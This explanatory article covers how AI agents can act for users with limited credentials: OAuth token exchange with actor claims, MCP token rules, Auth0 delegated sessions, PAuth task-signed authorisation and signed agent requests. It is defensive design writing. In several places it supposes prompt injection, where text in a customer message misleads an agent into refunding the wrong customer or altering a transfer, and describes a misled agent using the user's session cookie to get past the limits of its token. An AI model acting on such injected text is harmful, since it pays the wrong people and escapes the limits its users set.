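The subject token identifies the person the request is for, and the actor token identifies who is acting. If the agent leaves out the actor token, it may get a token that carries only Ines's name, which is impersonation again. With both tokens, the identity provider can issue one that decodes to this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "ines-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-returns-07" },
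  "aud": "https://api.support.example",
  "scope": "orders.read refunds.create",
  "iat": 1768422600,
  "exp": 1768423200
}
```

Ines is the subject (`sub`). The actor claim (`act`) names who is acting for her. The token is valid only at the shop's interface (`aud`) and expires at 20:40.

At 20:31 the agent starts a sub-agent to look up an order. The sub-agent makes an exchange of its own, with the first agent's token as the subject token, and gets this:

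```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "ines-4471",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-lookup-12",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-returns-07" }
  },
  "aud": "https://api.support.example",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "iat": 1768422660,
  "exp": 1768422780
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, and the inner one names the agent that delegated to it. The sub-agent has two minutes and can't issue refunds, whatever a customer's message persuades it to try. The shop can also write a far more useful log entry than before:

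```text
20:31:04  user=ines  actor=agent-lookup-12  via=agent-returns-07  action=order.read  order=A-20533  ok
```

### What the shop checks, and what it has to decide

Before acting on a request, the shop's server should check that:

- the signature belongs to the shop's identity provider
- `aud` names this server and `exp` hasn't passed
- `scope` covers the requested action
- Ines herself still has permission
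- the current actor may do this for her.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard treats earlier actors, which are named in the inner `act`, as information only. Suppose the shop bans `agent-returns-07`, and that agent delegates to one the shop still trusts. The server isn't meant to reject the request because of the inner name, so the identity provider has to enforce the ban by refusing the token exchange.

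Whether it refuses depends on each company's policy, because the standard gives the format of the request but not which agents may act for which users. A token can list in advance who may act for its subject, using an optional field called `may_act`. According to Descope, which sells login software, the new token's scope is typically narrower than the old one's, but that depends on what the program requests and what the identity provider allows. Sound delegation requires permissions to narrow along the chain, and these tokens make that possible but not automatic. Descope also notes that the original token stays valid after the exchange, so if the first agent hands its own token to the sub-agent, the sub-agent gets the wider permissions. Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a guide from another vendor, warns that the standard omits details a company needs for a secure exchange.

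The shop also has to trust the identity provider's record of the chain, because the standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. In a June version of their proposal, Prasad and colleagues describe six ways to preserve and check the chain, which differ partly in how much of it the recipient may see. For example, the courier might want to prove that one of its agents is acting without showing the shop every agent it runs. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a problem that may cause more trouble in practice, which is that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent the actor. Both documents are drafts. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would go further and add evidence of an agent's origin and integrity to the login standard that payroll uses.

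### The rules for MCP servers

Many agents already use OAuth tokens through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the July 2026 revision, which WorkOS (2026) described as current in September, a protected MCP server accepts access tokens, and the agent's application is an OAuth client acting for the user (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Authorisation remains optional, so an MCP server may have none of this.

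A client that does use it must name the server when it requests a token. Under the Model Context Protocol's audience rules, the server must check that the token was meant for it. The server also may not forward the token to another service, as TinyFish explains in a post on these rules. If the shop's refund server needs to contact the bank, it must get a separate token for that. Otherwise, a server that received Ines's token for one purpose could use it for another, and the bank would have no way to tell.

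The July revision also changed how clients identify themselves. The earlier method let any program register through a public address and receive credentials. South called this a critical security flaw because it produced large numbers of anonymous clients. Anyone could register a name, so the name on a consent screen was weak evidence of who made the client. The new method uses a web address as the client's identifier, and the client's maker publishes the client's name and other details there. The shop can then see that Returns Helper belongs to a particular domain, but must still decide whether to trust that domain.

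### A web session that records the agent

An MCP server or an API doesn't help an agent that has to work through ordinary web pages. Auth0's *Session Delegation* describes an alternative in which one party gets a web session as another user and the session records both identities. Its main use is to let support workers see what a customer sees, but Auth0 also lists AI agents as possible actors.

In Ines's case, the agent's software would authenticate itself, and a program at the shop would send Auth0 an exchange request with the agent's token as the actor token. The shop's own code at Auth0 would then decide whether this agent may act for Ines. If so, Auth0 would return a transfer token, which lasts only 60 seconds in Auth0's example. The agent's browser would carry it to the support application, which would redeem it for tokens with Ines as the subject and the agent in the actor claim.

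The session expires after two hours, even if the agent is still active. The agent gets no refresh token, and Auth0 ties the session to one IP address. If the login would require a second factor or a consent screen, it fails without showing a prompt.

According to its notes on session behaviour, Auth0 also won't start a delegated session in a browser that already has an active Auth0 session on the same domain. Ines's agent therefore couldn't use a delegated session in the browser profile where she is logged in through Auth0, and would need a separate profile or a cloud browser. This is inconvenient when she only wants help with the page she has open, but it keeps the agent from accessing her session cookie.

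The session records only one actor, so it can't show that the returns agent started a sub-agent. Auth0 allows up to five levels of actors in ordinary exchanged tokens. The actor claim doesn't reduce Ines's permissions by itself. The shop's developer has to write code that reads the claim and limits what the agent can do, for example by letting it prepare refunds but not issue them. If the application sets its own session cookie after the login, the developer also has to carry the actor's name and the two-hour limit into that session.

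Auth0 announced Session Delegation on 7 August 2026, and its documentation still labels the feature Early Access. The exchange system it is built on became generally available on 28 August, but Releasebot's *Auth0 Release Notes* (2026), which covers updates up to 23 November, lists no general release of Session Delegation.

WorkOS sells a similar feature for support staff, described in *How to let support agents act as a user* (2026). Sessions end after 60 minutes, require a stated reason and carry the staff member's email in the actor claim. The shop can end a session early when the ticket closes, but WorkOS notes that a crashed tab will never send that command, so the 60-minute limit is the real safeguard. WorkOS also says that a misbehaving agent could repeat an action a few thousand times within the hour, whereas a person looks at one page at a time.

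### Authorising the task instead of the tool

None of these credentials would have stopped the refund for all ten lamps, because the scope `refunds.create` permits a £480 refund as well as a £48 one, on any order.

A limit on the task would have to come from Ines's request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating a user's instruction into structured permissions that a program can enforce and a person can review. It distinguishes limits on what an agent may do from limits on what it may access, though one often implies the other.

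One way to translate the request is to match it with a list of permissions. *CAPMAS* trains a small model to place users' requests near the descriptions of the tools they need. Its best version took 17 milliseconds and never chose more than 10 of the 3,176 available tools. That removes nearly all the unnecessary access, but the model found exactly the right set for only about 91% of requests, on average. The test also used permissions that the model had seen in training, on the reasonable assumption that a company knows its own systems. The model produces only a list of tools, so Ines's agent would get the refund tool without the £48 limit.

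Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, try to authorise the exact values as well. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of her task, and each server works out for itself which call the task should produce. In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account, but only if the balance is above $1,000. That task gives Chase a rule like this:

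```text
let bal = Citi.getBalance(my Citi account)
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer(my Chase account, my Citi account, bal / 4)
```

A language model at Chase translates the task into simple code, and an ordinary program extracts the rule from that code. The model sees the signed task and the descriptions of the tools, but no web pages or email that could mislead it. Then the payment goes through these steps:

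1. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signature that links the number to this question.
2. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and passes on Citi's signed answer.
3. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and gets 300.
4. The amount and the recipient match the rule, so Chase makes the transfer.

If injected text makes the agent ask for $301 or name a different recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer. The agent can't invent a larger balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

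Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They also sent 634 calls that the tasks didn't require, with altered amounts or recipients, unnecessary tools or skipped conditions. PAuth blocked all 634 and referred them to the user. All 100 tasks ran without an extra question when the researchers had spelled out every value in the task, but only 71 did with the original wording.

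The 71 is probably closer to what users would experience. One original task was to check and update next month's rent, and the researchers had to add the new amount. The agent can fill in such gaps and show the user the revised task before she signs it, but then she has to notice any it filled in wrongly. Even so, 44 of the tasks needed at least three calls, and approving one complete task is easier than approving each call.

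PAuth works much better for payments than for email. If the recipient's address depends on a model's reading of a file, the server can't predict it and has to request approval. The generated code also can't contain loops, so "refund today's returns" would be awkward when nobody knows how many there are. Each server sees the text of the whole task, so a user who asks her agent to pay a clinic and email her sister tells the bank about both. Running the model costs each server's operator between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average.

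Hossen's authority envelope gate also compares a request with a task, but its list holds fixed values, while PAuth can handle a value that is unknown until another server supplies it.

### Signing requests with the operator's key

The company that runs an agent can identify it to websites without changing how the user logs in. In Web Bot Auth, a proposal under discussion at the internet standards body IETF, the company publishes a public key on its own website. The agent signs parts of each request with the matching private key and adds the signature and the company's web address as headers. The site receiving the request fetches the public key and verifies the signature. Another program can copy the agent's `User-Agent` header, but it can't sign new requests as that agent without the private key.

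A request can carry both the signature and Ines's cookie. The shop would then know that the request used her session and came through a particular company's agent, but not what she had asked the agent to do. This would help the shop distinguish her cloud agent from a thief with a copied cookie. It is harder to arrange for an agent on a laptop, because the laptop's owner and any malware can get at a private key stored there.

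IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a July draft, builds a fuller system on the same kind of signature. A website could use the system only to identify an agent, or it could also have other parties vouch for the agent's access.

Agent makers have a reason to hesitate to sign their requests, since a signature would have made it easier for Amazon to block Perplexity's Assistant. A site that welcomes agents can encourage signing with incentives such as fewer fraud checks for signed requests.

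### How the credentials compare with the cookie

| Credential | Names the agent? | Limits the action? | Expires by itself? | Allows separate revocation? | Works on sites with no interface for agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | No | Only to what the user may do | Yes, but activity may postpone it | No, if user and agent share the session | Yes |
| OAuth access token | Names the client program | To its scopes | Yes, but a refresh token can replace it | Yes, sometimes after a few minutes' delay | No |
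| Exchanged token with an actor claim | Yes | To its scopes | Yes | Yes, if the identity provider supports it | No |
| Auth0 delegated session | Yes, one actor | Only if the application adds limits | Yes, after two hours | Yes, it is a separate session | Works with ordinary pages, but the site must use Auth0 and allow it |
| PAuth task | Not its purpose | To the values in the task | Ends with the task | A server could delete the task's rules | No |
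| Signed request with a cookie | Names the operator | No | The signature does, but the cookie may last | A site can block the operator, but for all its users | Yes, though a site that doesn't check learns nothing |

### Sites that accept only a cookie

The last column gives the strongest practical argument for keeping the cookie, since small sites such as a parish council's are unlikely to build an API for agents. South's paper strongly favors delegation but acknowledges that agents working through the screen bypass every control built for APIs.

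A few suppliers provide the login systems for many sites, so a change at one of them can reach thousands of businesses. One of them, Auth0, began beta support for the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, in November 2026. A user signs in on the company's own login page and gives one agent limited access, which she can later withdraw. Auth0 says personal agents now often log in by replaying the user's password, which fails when a site requires a passkey. For sites that already have OAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that checks each call against the task before forwarding it, so the site doesn't have to change.

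Banks and large shops will adopt these measures long before the parish council does. Until then, an agent will often have both a limited token and access to the user's session cookie, which can let it do things the token doesn't allow. If Returns Helper has a token that only lets it read orders, but Ines's support page is open in the same browser, a misled agent can click "Refund" there, using her cookie instead of the token. The token's limits protect the shop only if the agent runs in a browser profile without her logins, or if the server requires more than a cookie for certain refunds.

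### Broad scopes and quick approvals

Scopes are often too coarse to express what a user wants. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `files.read`, which doesn't specify which files the agent needs, why it needs them, who may see the contents or when the job is finished. Even choosing the smallest sufficient scope can be difficult. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published permissions for 517 APIs, where a function may accept any one of several scopes and the developer chooses which to use. Two sufficient choices may each permit something the other doesn't, so neither is smaller.

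An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permission to take a specific action, such as refunding £48 on order A-20417. Sharma and colleagues object that a long task would then need an approval for every call. That objection is fair if the program uses the extension for everything, but weaker if it uses it only for one large payment. Coarse scopes are also much better than none. A sub-agent with only `orders.read` may see orders it doesn't need, but it can't send money.

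But more precise permissions mean more questions for the user, and South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply. MCP recommends that agents start with few scopes and request more as needed, which is sound but adds prompts. *AI Identity* (2026) doubts that approval on a separate device, the method Ines used on the train, can keep up with autonomous agents.

A company can solve part of this with Cross App Access, which Auth0 supports in early access. The company's administrators control which applications may connect, and employees no longer approve each connection. An administrator is more likely than a busy employee to read the permissions, but can't know whether Ines wants to refund this customer £480, so the shop still needs to ask her. PAuth reduces many questions to one, but its security depends on the user reviewing each task carefully before she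 submits it. People may read one clear sentence about their own request more carefully than a stream of tool calls, but the PAuth experiments didn't test that.

### A correct token in a misled agent

An agent can misuse a token that passes every check. Suppose Returns Helper has a token with the right user, actor, audience and scope, but reads a message that leads it to refund the wrong customer. The shop has an accurate record of which agent made the refund, but it has still paid the wrong customer.

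Binding the token to a key doesn't change this. DPoP makes the client prove with each request that it holds a private key, much as device-bound sessions do for cookies. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a DPoP setup passed all eight of its prepared checks, including attempts to use a stolen token without the key and to replay an old proof. But a misled agent has the right key, so it can still provide valid proofs.

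In the same paper, tokens also carry explicit lists of permitted actions and resources. Researchers write these lists before the agent starts, and the agent can't extend them. This answers the objection better. If the token permits a refund only on order A-20417, another customer gets no money even if their message fools the agent. Some designs go further and keep the credential away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian, a separate program that holds the credentials, checks that the user's grant covers the agent's request, and carries out the request itself.

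A narrow token doesn't prevent mistakes within its limits. If Ines tells the agent to refund order A-20533 and forgets to mention that only one of the ten lamps was broken, a token for that order may still permit the full £480 refund. To catch the mistake, the shop would need its own record of which lamps the customer reported broken.
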